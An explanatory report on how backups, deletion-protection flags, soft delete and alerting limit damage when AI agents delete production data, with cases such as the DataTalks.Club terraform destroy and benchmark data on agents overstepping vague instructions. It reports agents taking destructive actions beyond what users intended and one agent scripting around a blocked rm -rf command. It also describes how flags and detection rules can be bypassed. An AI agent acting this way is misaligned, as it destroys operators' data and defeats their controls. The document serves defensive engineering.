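# Backups, deletion protection and recovery as safeguards against AI agent mistakes

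## How recovery differs from restricting what an agent may do

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling the programming interfaces of other services, with little or no human approval of each step. Software companies use them to write code and to operate the servers and databases that the code runs on. An agent needs credentials to do this, which are the passwords, keys or access tokens that a cloud provider (a company that rents out servers and storage) uses to recognise an account. The provider checks the credential and carries out the request, but it cannot check whether the account's owner wanted the result. An agent that misreads its task can therefore delete a live database with a valid request. Backups, deletion protection and undo functions limit the damage once the provider has accepted such a request.

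The hosting company Railway ran into this problem in 2026, when an agent deleted the production storage of its customer PocketOS. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the request "was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honoured one from an automated build. Reports of agents doing harm without an attacker have become much more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, lists 13 of this kind for 2025 and 77 for the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The catalogue covers more than deletions, and 28 of its entries come from AI vendors' own evaluations. The number of incidents also grows with the number of agents in use, so the rise does not mean that a given task has become riskier.

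### Preventing, detecting and reversing

Preventive measures act before a command runs. They include narrower credentials, sandboxes (isolated environments that contain mistakes) and a person who approves each command. Detection, through logs, alarms and checks on stored data, helps people notice damage sooner. Recovery measures restore the earlier state.

Prevention has one clear advantage over recovery because some actions can't be undone. Restoring a backup, for example, doesn't make a leaked password secret again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, 17% of which were leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys.

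A permission covers a type of action, and the same type of action can be harmless in one task and ruinous in another. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed their work. Their machines also held credentials for the production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents sent production systems the command DROP TABLE, which deletes a table and its contents. Both times the target was a scratch table that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the commands as security incidents. In another task, an agent with the same settings and credentials could have deleted data the company needed. The paper presents this as a single anonymised case and does not estimate how common such set-ups are.

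Approval prompts offer limited protection. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the prompts they see. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but a person who approves such a high share is probably not reading closely. Tighter permissions have drawbacks too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relays one organisation's account of a year of agent deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents working with incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences.

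The sooner a data loss is detected, the more time remains to recover from it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large services, contrasts a loss in which a million rows become ten within a minute with one in which ten rows vanish every minute for weeks. Anyone would notice the first, but the second can go unnoticed for longer than the retention window, the period during which an older state is still available. For this reason, Gmail's engineers run automatic checks on stored mail and expect any bug that makes the data inconsistent to be detected within 24 hours.

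### Copies of data and the two recovery objectives

Organisations use two figures to set how much data loss and downtime they can accept. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most recent data, measured in time, that they accept losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest they accept waiting for the service to work again. *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)*, a planning guide from Amazon Web Services, defines both this way. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the RPO as the point in time to which the data must be restored, which is equivalent in practice.

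Suppose a shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. every night, and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. The shop loses fifteen hours of orders, and if the restore takes six hours, it reopens at 11 p.m. With an RPO of one hour and an RTO of eight hours, it has met its RTO but missed its RPO by fourteen hours. The RTO deserves as much attention as the RPO, because a complete restore can still come too late. Google describes an email provider that declared its users' mail lost after a long outage, then found several days later that it could recover everything. By then, users had set up accounts elsewhere.

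Whether an organisation meets these objectives depends on what kind of copy it keeps. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. A replica is a second running database that repeats every change to the first, so it can share the load or take over after a hardware failure. A backup stays as it was when someone made it, and an organisation can load it back into the application. Google calls a copy that an organisation can't load back an archive.

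A replica is not a backup, because it copies deletions along with every other change. Google's chapter states that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* gives a typical replication delay of under a second for one of its databases, even between distant regions, so an engineer who notices a bad command after a minute will find the data missing from both copies.

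Some replicas do not immediately copy a deletion. Amazon's file storage service, S3, does not by default pass deletions on to the replicated copy. An operator can also set a database replica to lag behind the original. AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* demonstrates this with a twelve-hour lag. In its example, a user drops a database at 22:14. The operator pauses the replica, lets it catch up to about four minutes before the drop, checks that the database is there and makes the replica the new primary. The longest possible lag is 24 hours, so somebody has to notice the deletion within a day, and AWS says the feature does not replace automated backups. An agent using a credential with full rights over the account could also delete the lagging replica.

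### Control plane and data plane

A destructive request can reach data through a provider's control plane or its data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the control plane as the administrative interfaces used to create, read, update, delete and list resources. A call that deletes a whole database server goes through these interfaces. The data plane gives access to the contents of a resource, so it carries a DROP TABLE command sent over an ordinary database connection.

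The two routes often use different credentials, and a safeguard on one may not protect the other. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a lock that stops users from deleting a database but not from deleting its data through queries. Such a lock would have made no difference to the two agents with the scratch tables. Similarly, careful limits on a database user do not help if the agent also holds a token that can delete the server.

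### The chance of permanent loss

The chance of losing data for good is the product of two factors:

P(permanent loss) = P(a destructive action goes through) × P(no usable copy remains, given that it did)

Restricting an agent makes it less likely to delete data, while recovery measures make a deletion less likely to be permanent. To illustrate with invented figures, if an agent has a 2% chance per year of deleting a production database, and no backup is usable in 5% of such cases, the chance of permanent loss is 2% × 5%, or 0.1% a year.

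If the credential that deleted the database can also delete the backups, and the same mistake removes both, the second factor approaches 1 and the yearly risk approaches 2%, twenty times as much. Stricter permissions that halve the first factor still leave a risk of 1%, ten times that of an operator who changed no permissions but kept the backups out of reach.

The second factor is a conditional probability, and this is easy to get wrong. An operator might look at how often backups fail in ordinary times, find 5%, and put that into the formula. But that 5% reflects empty files, broken disks and lost encryption keys. It leaves out the cases in which one event destroys the original and the copies together. Write *c* for the chance of such a common loss, *q* for the chance that any one copy fails for its own reasons, and *k* for the number of copies:

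P(no usable copy remains, given the action) = c + (1 − c) × q^k

With *c* at zero and *q* at 5%, a second copy lowers the result from 5% to 0.25%. With *c* at 20%, one copy gives 24% and three copies give 20.01%, and adding more copies never brings it below 20%. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, uses a more detailed model of replicated storage and reaches the same conclusion, that adding replicas helps little unless they are also made more independent. One of its examples is human error. If a single administration controls all the replicas, one mistake can damage them all, and an agent with an administrator's token could make the same kind of mistake.

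Few figures exist for the second factor. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that make clear whether recovery was possible, 40% describe damage beyond repair (23% total loss, 17% partial), and in another 29% recovery took substantial effort. People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they got back in a minute, and some of the reports involve personal data that nobody had backed up. A company with working backups should suffer irreparable damage in far fewer than 40% of incidents.

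A copy is independent if no credential that can destroy the original can also destroy the copy. Copies that aren't independent offer little protection against an agent's mistake, no matter how many there are or how far away the provider keeps them. A copy in a second region under the same login is not independent, but one in a second account with its own credentials can be. AWS recommends copying backups across accounts to defend against insiders and stolen accounts.

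Applying the test takes more than reading the agent's list of permissions, because the agent may have indirect routes to the backups. Jarmak notes that it may be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that defines its own rights, find a stored administrator token, or ask another service with wider rights to act for it. The ability to shorten a backup's retention period also counts, because making a backup expire early has nearly the same effect as deleting it. Jarmak advises attempting the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity, requiring that the system itself deny it, and repeating the attempt whenever roles or tools change. The direct evidence for this advice is thin, consisting of two self-reported accounts from practitioners, but an operator can still check whether one credential can delete both the live data and its backups. A backup that passes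 may still be unusable, which only a restore test will reveal.

### How often agents overstep

The first factor would matter less if agents reliably kept to what their users meant. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, measures whether agents do this when instructions are incomplete. It contains 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the combined work of building and operating software, such as deleting stale branches of code, rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

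Every task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how precisely they name the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording. The agents ran in isolated containers with approval prompts off, using real tools where possible and simulated ones for heavy services.

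A program compared the environment before and after each run. It recorded a "wrong target" if the agent acted on any object other than the intended one, and "overscope" if the action was broader or more destructive than the task required, even on the right object. A run with either fault counts as an overstep. The researchers tested three models inside three agent programs, in five combinations. The last column below is the overstep rate divided by the share of runs in which the agent acted.

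| Agent program and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Oversteps, all runs | Oversteps, runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of 55.8% to 67.8% as a share of all runs, but it applies only to runs in which the agent acted. Among those runs, DeepSeek-v4 and Claude Code overstepped equally often. DeepSeek-v4 still overstepped in far more runs overall because it seldom refrained from acting.

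Mistakes depended mostly on how vaguely the prompt identified the target. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the wording was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This may be the most important result for recovery, since an operator cannot count on an agent to be more careful around the systems that are hardest to restore. Overscope was most frequent in work on live infrastructure, at 77.2% for tasks involving capacity, monitoring and the like, though the paper says in one place that this figure covers seven task families and in another that it covers three.

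None of this gives a yearly probability to put into the formula. Only one wording in 32 is fully explicit, so the averages depend heavily on prompts that the researchers designed to be vague. Two of the three models are their makers' smaller versions, and stronger ones may behave differently. Ji and colleagues call the benchmark a "lower-bound stress test", but the extra context in a real system could lower the rates as easily as raise them. The experiment does establish that agents will often act on a plausible reading of an unclear instruction when they could have asked for clarification.

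### The path of a destructive request

Suppose an agent sends the provider a valid request to delete a production database server. If deletion protection is on, the provider refuses. An agent whose credential also covers the server's settings can turn the protection off and try again. The provider may then apply soft delete, which hides the server but keeps its data for a waiting period. An operator who notices before that period ends can cancel the deletion.

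Some services have no waiting period, and a DROP TABLE command inside the database bypasses both the deletion-protection flag and any waiting period. The operator then needs point-in-time recovery, which means loading an older full copy and replaying the log of later changes up to just before the bad command. This works only if the copy and the log survive, and they may not if the provider stored them with the deleted server. If they are lost, the operator can restore only from a backup that the agent's credentials could not reach, and loses everything written since that backup ran.

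## Deletion protection flags and what a delete command takes with it

While a resource's deletion protection flag is on, the provider refuses every request to delete the resource, even from an administrator. To delete it, someone must first turn the flag off in a separate request. AWS added such a flag to RDS, its managed database service, in September 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the service enforces the flag in the web console, on the command line and through the API, which scripts and agents call.

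The flag is most useful when nobody meant to delete anything. Many companies describe their servers and databases in text files and use a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform to make the real resources match. Some properties of a running resource can't be changed, so when someone edits one in the file, Terraform destroys the resource and creates a replacement. Pavan K (2018), in *prevent deletion of my rds instance created by modules*, reported losing a production database after a colleague applied a change without realising that it involved a deletion. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool of this kind, can also replace a database unexpectedly. AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)* warns that if a user restores a database from a snapshot and a later update omits the snapshot's name from the file, CloudFormation creates an empty database and deletes the original. With the flag on, RDS would reject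 the delete request in both cases.

The flag offers less protection against a caller that has wrongly decided to delete the resource, because the error message often explains how to get past it. When EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, refuses to delete a protected machine, the error message includes the name of the attribute to change. Terraform's error for a protected Google database ends with "Set it to false to proceed with instance deletion". In *How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user wanted to stop seeing that error, which appeared because Terraform was trying to replace the database on every run and the flag was blocking it. An agent asked to make the error go away could easily have followed the instruction in it.

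The evidence that agents work around refusals in this way is anecdotal. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, relays a story from Twitter in which a user blocked rm -rf, a command that deletes files, and the coding agent Codex wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

### Defaults and exceptions

Whether an RDS database starts out with deletion protection depends on how it was created. The flag is on by default for databases created in the console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. It is off by default for databases created through the API, according to AWS's *CreateDBInstance*, and for those created in Terraform, according to a copy of its AWS documentation hosted by OpenFabr. Agents usually work through the command line, the API or Terraform, so the databases they create will normally lack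 protection unless the instructions or the company's templates specify it. Databases created through the API also keep automated backups for only one day by default, although the caller can set this to as many as 35.

Aurora, a version of RDS that groups database servers into clusters, applies the flag to the cluster. A caller can still delete individual servers in a protected cluster.

On EC2 the equivalent setting is termination protection, which is off by default. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several ways a protected machine can still be deleted. If the machine is configured to terminate on shutdown, an ordinary shutdown command from inside it deletes it, so an agent with a terminal on the server needs no AWS permissions to delete it. Auto Scaling, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, can also remove protected ones. AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection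 to control instance termination* adds that a person can do the same by hand with the Auto Scaling version of the terminate command. Spot instances, which AWS sells cheaply and can take back at any time, can't have termination protection.

A request to terminate several EC2 machines can also partly succeed. Suppose an agent tries to terminate four machines, two in each of two availability zones (separate locations within a region), and only one has protection. EC2 keeps both machines in the protected machine's zone, terminates both in the other zone and reports that the request failed. An agent or engineer who reads only the error could conclude that no machines were terminated.

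Azure uses locks, which an administrator can attach to a resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two levels of lock, CanNotDelete, which blocks deletion, and ReadOnly, which also blocks changes. Resources inherit the lock of their group, including resources added later, so a database that an agent creates in a locked group is protected from the start. Azure also handles bulk deletion more cautiously than EC2. If one resource in a group is locked, an attempt to delete the group fails and deletes nothing.

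Azure locks don't stop someone from cancelling the subscription, although Microsoft then deactivates the resources and deletes them only after a waiting period. Locks can also interfere with backups. Azure's backup service keeps at most 18 restore points for a virtual machine and has to remove old ones to make room. A delete lock on the resource group that holds them prevents this, and the backups begin to fail.

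Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* lists deletion protection as off by default for Google's managed databases, except those created in the console or with Terraform. The Terraform exception needs checking, because Terraform has two settings with similar names. The one that is on by default, deletion_protection, stops only Terraform from deleting the database, according to the copy of the Google documentation at OpenFabr. The other setting also blocks deletion through the API, the command line and the console. An operator who relies on the Terraform-only setting has no protection against an agent that runs Google's delete command.

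Even Google's wider flag does not stop anyone from deleting a backup or the project that contains the database. A clone of a protected database inherits the flag, but a read replica does not. Google's virtual machines have a separate flag, which is off by default. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion*, this flag does not cover machines in managed instance groups, which Google creates and replaces automatically.

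### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Terraform has its own safeguard, prevent_destroy. When an engineer adds it to a resource's block in the configuration file, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource. It applies to the terraform destroy command and to replacements, so it would probably have saved Pavan K's database.

Only Terraform enforces prevent_destroy, so the setting does not stop an agent from deleting the database through the AWS command line. An agent that does use Terraform can usually edit the file that contains the setting, because its job includes changing such files.

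The prevent_destroy setting also stops working if someone removes the resource's whole block from the configuration file. Terraform keeps a separate record of the real resources it manages, called the state file, and destroys any resource that is in the state file but not in the configuration. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform does not store prevent_destroy in the state file, so the setting can't prevent the deletion once the block is gone. An agent tidying up a configuration file could therefore delete a database by removing a block that looked unused.

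Engineers also have practical reasons to leave prevent_destroy out. It accepts only a literal true or false, so a company that uses one template for test and production can't use a variable to turn it on for production alone. HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible to apply. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from destruction by any means. The reply was that only a policy in an external system could do this, since Terraform must always give users a way to change their own configuration.

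The two safeguards work well together. The provider's flag blocks deletions from any tool but protects only the resource it is set on, while Terraform's setting stops an entire Terraform plan before any deletion begins but doesn't affect other tools.

### Damage that a flag does not prevent

Deletion protection does not block commands that change the data inside a database. An agent connected to a protected database can still run DROP TABLE, or run DELETE FROM orders without a condition, which removes every row and leaves an empty table. It can also run an UPDATE without a condition and write the same delivery address into every order. Overwriting may take the longest to discover, because the table still exists and has the right number of rows. Only the database user's permissions can prevent these commands, and only a backup or a log of changes can reverse them once the database has saved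 the result.

Some services offer the same deletion on both the control plane and the data plane. In Azure, a delete lock on a storage account blocks the control-plane operation for deleting a file share but not the data-plane one, so Microsoft recommends that customers use the control-plane operation. An agent will use whichever operation its software library calls.

### Permission to clear the flag

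How easily an operator can withhold the right to clear the flag depends on the provider.

| Setting | Permission that turns it off | What else the permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | rds:ModifyDBInstance | Other changes to the database, including how long backups last |
| EC2 termination protection | Permission to modify instance attributes | Other changes to the machine's settings |
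| Azure lock | Microsoft.Authorization/locks/* | Creating and removing locks |
| Google managed database | cloudsql.instances.update | Other edits to the database's settings |
| Google virtual machine | compute.instances.create | Creating virtual machines |

Azure most clearly separates permission to delete a resource from permission to remove its lock. Its Owner and User Access Administrator roles include the right to manage locks, as do some specialised roles, but an operator can give an agent a role without that right. The agent can then create and delete ordinary resources, but its attempts to delete a locked one will fail.

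RDS has no separate permission for the deletion protection flag. AWS publishes an automated procedure for turning the flag on, and it requires only one permission to change RDS, the general one for modifying a database. An agent needs the same permission to resize databases, so an agent that can resize a database can also clear its flag. The operator can still withhold the permission to delete databases, and then the agent can't delete one even if it clears the flag. If the agent needs to delete test databases, the operator can limit both the modify and delete permissions to those databases.

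These limits can fail when the agent doesn't contact the provider directly. In many companies, an agent edits the Terraform files and an automated pipeline applies them using its own, broader credentials. An agent with no AWS permissions can then clear the flag by changing true to false in a file that the pipeline applies without review. The operator therefore has to control who can approve a change to that line.

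### Alerts when someone clears the flag

Teams can set up an alert for when someone turns off a deletion protection flag. The security company Elastic publishes a rule for this, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, which searches AWS's activity log for successful requests that set the RDS flag to false. Elastic advises investigators to check who made the change, whether a planned migration explains it, and whether a deletion or a change to the backups happened shortly before or after.

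The alert will often arrive too late to prevent the deletion. Each time the rule runs, it searches roughly the last six minutes of the log, and an agent can send the delete request seconds after clearing the flag. A prompt alert still helps with recovery, because some of the remaining copies exist only for a few days.

Version 11 of the rule ignores changes made through Terraform or Pulumi, a similar tool. The exclusion presumably reduces false alarms, because engineers often clear the flag through these tools when they retire a database. But if a company's agents run Terraform, they will most likely clear the flag that way too. An agent can set the flag to false in the file, apply the change and then destroy the database without triggering this rule.

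The operator can delete the exclusion and accept more false alarms. Elastic's version of the rule for release 8.19 has no such exclusion. The operator can also check the state of the database instead of looking for a particular request. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*, a ready-made check in the monitoring service AWS Config, runs when a configuration changes, regardless of which tool changed it, and marks any RDS database whose flag is off. It also finds databases that never had the flag on, which Elastic's rule misses because nobody sent a request to clear it.

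### What an RDS delete request removes

Once deletion protection is off, the options in the delete request determine which copies survive. The two main kinds in RDS are automated backups, which RDS makes and keeps for the retention period, and manual snapshots, which customers take and which remain until someone deletes them. The request can also include an option to take a final snapshot just before RDS deletes the database.

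| Copy | If the API caller leaves the option at its default | If the caller changes the option |
|---|---|---|
| Final snapshot | RDS takes one, under a name the caller must supply | No final snapshot |
| Automated backups in the same region | RDS deletes them | RDS keeps them until their retention period ends |
| Automated backups copied to another region | RDS keeps them | No option in the request removes them |
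| Manual snapshots | RDS keeps them | No option in the request removes them |

RDS takes a final snapshot unless the caller declines it, but deletes the automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference for the request, also requires a name for the final snapshot, so a request that gives only the database's name fails. The caller can fix it by naming the snapshot or by skipping it, and AWS's sample request skips it. Anyone who copies the sample and changes only the database's name will delete the database and its local automated backups and keep no final snapshot.

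A database in a failed state can't produce a final snapshot, so the caller has to skip the snapshot to delete the database. An agent that tries to repair a failed database by deleting and recreating it would have only older backups to restore from.

Terraform follows the same default for automated backups. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer at the software company GitLab called this default surprising and asked for backups to be kept if Terraform accidentally deleted a database. The engineer expected the default to hurt users "in the worst way at the worst time", when they thought they had backups. Terraform takes a final snapshot by default, but shared templates can override that, and Pavan K found in 2018 that a popular RDS template skipped the snapshot.

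Keeping the automated backups may give an operator less time to recover a deleted database than they expect. RDS keeps the backups for the retention period the database had when it was deleted, which is one day by default for a database created through the API. If an agent deletes such a database on a Friday evening, the backups may expire before anyone returns on Monday.

Read replicas in the same region also survive when someone deletes the original database, because RDS turns each of them into a standalone database. A replica can therefore preserve the data when the whole server is deleted, even though it would have copied a DROP TABLE within moments. But terraform destroy will also delete the replica if it belongs to the same Terraform project.

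Manual snapshots and copies in another region survive this one request, but they are not independent copies, and the same agent could still delete them in a broader clean-up.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026 an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives a detailed timeline. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, and the agent recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev instead added the site to the existing project, which also managed the course platform.

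On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was working on a new laptop, but the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already created some duplicates of existing resources before Grigorev stopped it.

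Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview with Rootly, Grigorev recalls telling it not to touch production and to show a list first. While the agent worked, Grigorev copied an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list of managed resources now described the production system.

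The agent then proposed running terraform destroy, saying it would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev thought the state still listed only the duplicates, so he let the agent go ahead. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers.

Grigorev was calm at first, because RDS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The RDS event log listed that night's backup, but the backup was gone. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, then found a snapshot on its own side that did not appear in the customer's console. AWS made this snapshot available about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was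 the one from 2 a.m., it was 21 hours old at the time of the deletion. Grigorev does not mention whether any later submissions were lost.

The available safeguards would have made a difference once `terraform destroy` ran, but no deletion flag would have prevented the early mistakes, because flags don't stop a tool from creating duplicates or an agent from replacing a local file. Keeping the state file in shared storage, as Grigorev has done since, would have avoided the confusion that led to both mistakes.

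| Setting in place before the command | Likely result |
|---|---|
| prevent_destroy on the database | Terraform rejects the whole plan and the site stays up |
| RDS deletion protection | The database survives, but other parts of the system go and the site is down until someone rebuilds them |
| A final snapshot | The database goes, but a copy from about 11 p.m. remains |
| Automated backups kept after deletion | The database goes, but Grigorev can restore it without AWS's help |

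Whether prevent_destroy would have blocked the deletion depends on what the working folder contained. Grigorev had added the new site to the existing project, so the folder probably held the configuration for the production database, including any prevent_destroy setting. If the agent had brought in only the production state file, Terraform would have found no configuration block for the database and destroyed it despite the setting.

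The agent could also have responded to a refusal by removing the protection. But the refusal would have shown Grigorev and the agent the production database's name while both thought they were deleting duplicates. Given the earlier instruction to leave production alone, there is a good chance one of them would have stopped.

The last two settings would mainly have saved time. Grigorev later found that restoring from an automated backup took 20 to 30 minutes. If a copy had been available in the console, the database could have been back within an hour or so, although the rest of the system also needed rebuilding.

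Grigorev has since turned on both prevent_destroy and the RDS flag, but acknowledges that someone could still remove them from the command line. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for the project. A nightly job exports the data to files outside Terraform's control, and another checks that a backup restores. Grigorev kept a single AWS account to avoid extra work, so a credential with full rights to that account might still be able to delete both the database and the exported files. A locked backup vault would guard against that.

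The snapshot that saved the course platform was not part of Grigorev's own backup plan. AWS advises customers who delete a database by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after the delete request. However, the reference for that request describes the automated backups as unrecoverable. Grigorev noticed the deletion within minutes, but a customer who noticed after a week would have missed the six-day period.

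## Soft delete and delayed deletion

AWS could restore the DataTalks.Club database because a snapshot happened to survive the delete request. With soft delete, this kind of recovery is a documented feature, available until the retention window ends and the data is permanently removed, or purged. Soft delete has an advantage over a deletion protection flag because the provider accepts the delete request, so an agent gets no error message to work around.

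### How Railway delays a deletion

Railway stores its customers' data on volumes, which are virtual disks used by databases and other services. Since August 2025, customers who delete a volume in Railway's dashboard have had 48 hours to restore it. Deletion was final before that, according to Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025). Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains the feature and includes simplified code.

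The dashboard collects a customer's edits into a staged change, which the customer reviews before applying. If the change would destroy something, the server checks that the customer is an administrator and asks for the second factor if the account uses two-factor authentication. It then starts a workflow, a program that records each step so that it can wait two days and continue even if a server restarts.

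1. The workflow writes the planned purge time, 48 hours ahead, into a field called deletedAt in the volume's record.
2. It emails the administrators, who can restore the volume from a link in the message.
3. It waits until someone cancels the deletion or the 48 hours run out.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletedAt field and restores the volume.
5. If nobody cancels, it starts a second workflow, which detaches the volume from its services and destroys the data on the disk.

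If a step fails, the workflow clears the purge time and reports the error, so the data should survive most faults. But the code that decides whether to start the timer deletes the volume immediately if the caller has not asked for a delay, or if the user's identity or the ID of the staged change is missing. An API call that deletes a volume directly has no staged change, which may be why deletions through Railway's API skipped the delay until 2026, though Abdelwahab does not make that connection. Delaying the deletion or rejecting the request would be safer whenever the information is incomplete.

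### Noticing in time

Soft delete saves the data only if someone notices the deletion and reverses it before the purge:

time to notice + time to act < retention window

The time to act includes finding someone with the right access and working out how to undo the deletion, and it can include the restore itself. Google Cloud's *Soft Delete* warns users to start early enough for the restore to finish within the window. On Railway the undo takes one click, so nearly all of the 48 hours is available for noticing the deletion.

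Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the volume holds accounting records that nobody needs over the weekend. Railway purges it at 6 p.m. on Sunday. The staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion and 15 hours after the purge. With a seven-day window, they would have 105 hours left to restore the volume. If Monday is a public holiday, even a three-day window is too short, because 87 hours pass before anyone is back.

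The administrators could still save the records, but only if one of them reads the email notice at the weekend. An operator with a short window should therefore forward these notices to whoever is on call. Some windows are much shorter than Railway's. The storage company NetApp keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, so a volume that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. could be gone by 6 a.m., even on a weeknight.

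A short recovery window is less of a problem for a database that customers use constantly, because they will complain within minutes if it is deleted. Data that people rarely look at, such as archives, monthly reports and old backups, is most at risk.

### Who can purge the data early

A long window does not help if the agent can end it, and services differ on who has that power.

| Service | Retention window | Who can purge early |
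|---|---|---|
| Railway volumes | 48 hours | Nobody |
| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default, up to 90 | Nobody, but soft delete can't recover data from a deleted project |
| S3 with versioning | No limit unless a clean-up rule sets one | Anyone allowed to delete a named version |
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days by default, at least 7 | Anyone with the purge permission, unless purge protection is on |
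| Deleted-at column | Whatever the developers choose | Anyone who can delete rows directly |

Google Cloud Storage keeps files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. Its soft delete covers overwritten objects as well as deleted ones, so it also helps when an agent saves the wrong content under an existing name. According to Google Cloud, nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted object before its retention period ends. An agent with permission to update the bucket can turn soft delete off, but this affects only later deletions, according to Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete*. Objects the agent has already deleted therefore remain recoverable, but once soft delete is off, the agent can permanently delete everything left in the bucket. The change takes about 30 seconds to spread, so some objects deleted in that time might still be recoverable.

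By the report's test, Google's soft-deleted objects are independent of a credential that can only delete objects, but not of one that can delete the whole project.

If the customer has turned on versioning, S3 keeps the older versions of each object, and a plain delete request adds a delete marker as the newest version. Requests for the object then return a "not found" error, but removing the marker brings the object back, and S3 sets no time limit for doing this. A request that names a particular version deletes that version permanently, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, so people have no time to catch the mistake if an agent deletes versions this way.

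An agent could permanently delete object versions by following AWS's own examples. In the web console, a user has to type "permanently delete" first, but the documentation page that describes this step also includes a short Python function that deletes every version of an object without asking for confirmation. The function selects versions by the beginning of the object's name, so a call meant for "orders" would also delete every version of "orders-2025". AWS has separate permissions for plain deletes and for deleting a named version, and most agents need only the first. The operator should also withhold permission to edit a bucket's automatic clean-up rules, called lifecycle rules, because an agent could write one that deletes old versions.

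Azure Key Vault stores passwords and encryption keys, and losing a key can be as serious as losing the data it encrypts. Microsoft turns soft delete on for every new vault, and customers can't turn it off or change the retention period afterwards. However, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* lists a separate permission that lets its holder purge a deleted vault, which permanently removes it before that period ends. Purge protection is off by default. When it is on, neither the customer nor Microsoft can purge the vault early, according to Spectral's *Key vault should have purge protection enabled*, a security vendor's guide. Object lock similarly prevents early deletion of backups. By contrast, Tigris' *Soft Delete*, the documentation of a smaller storage provider, describes a menu from which a user can permanently remove a soft-deleted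 bucket without waiting.

Developers can also build soft delete into an application. They usually add a column such as deleted_at to a table and leave it empty for live rows. When a user deletes something, the application records the time in that column, and its queries then skip the row. Railway's code uses such a field to find active volumes. This method protects against an agent that uses the application's delete function. An agent connected directly to the database can bypass it, because a DELETE statement removes the row whatever the column contains.

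Railway can also keep a volume's database record after the purge, marked with a timestamp and a changed name. This record, known as a tombstone, helps engineers find out what happened, but they can't restore the data from it.

### The PocketOS deletion

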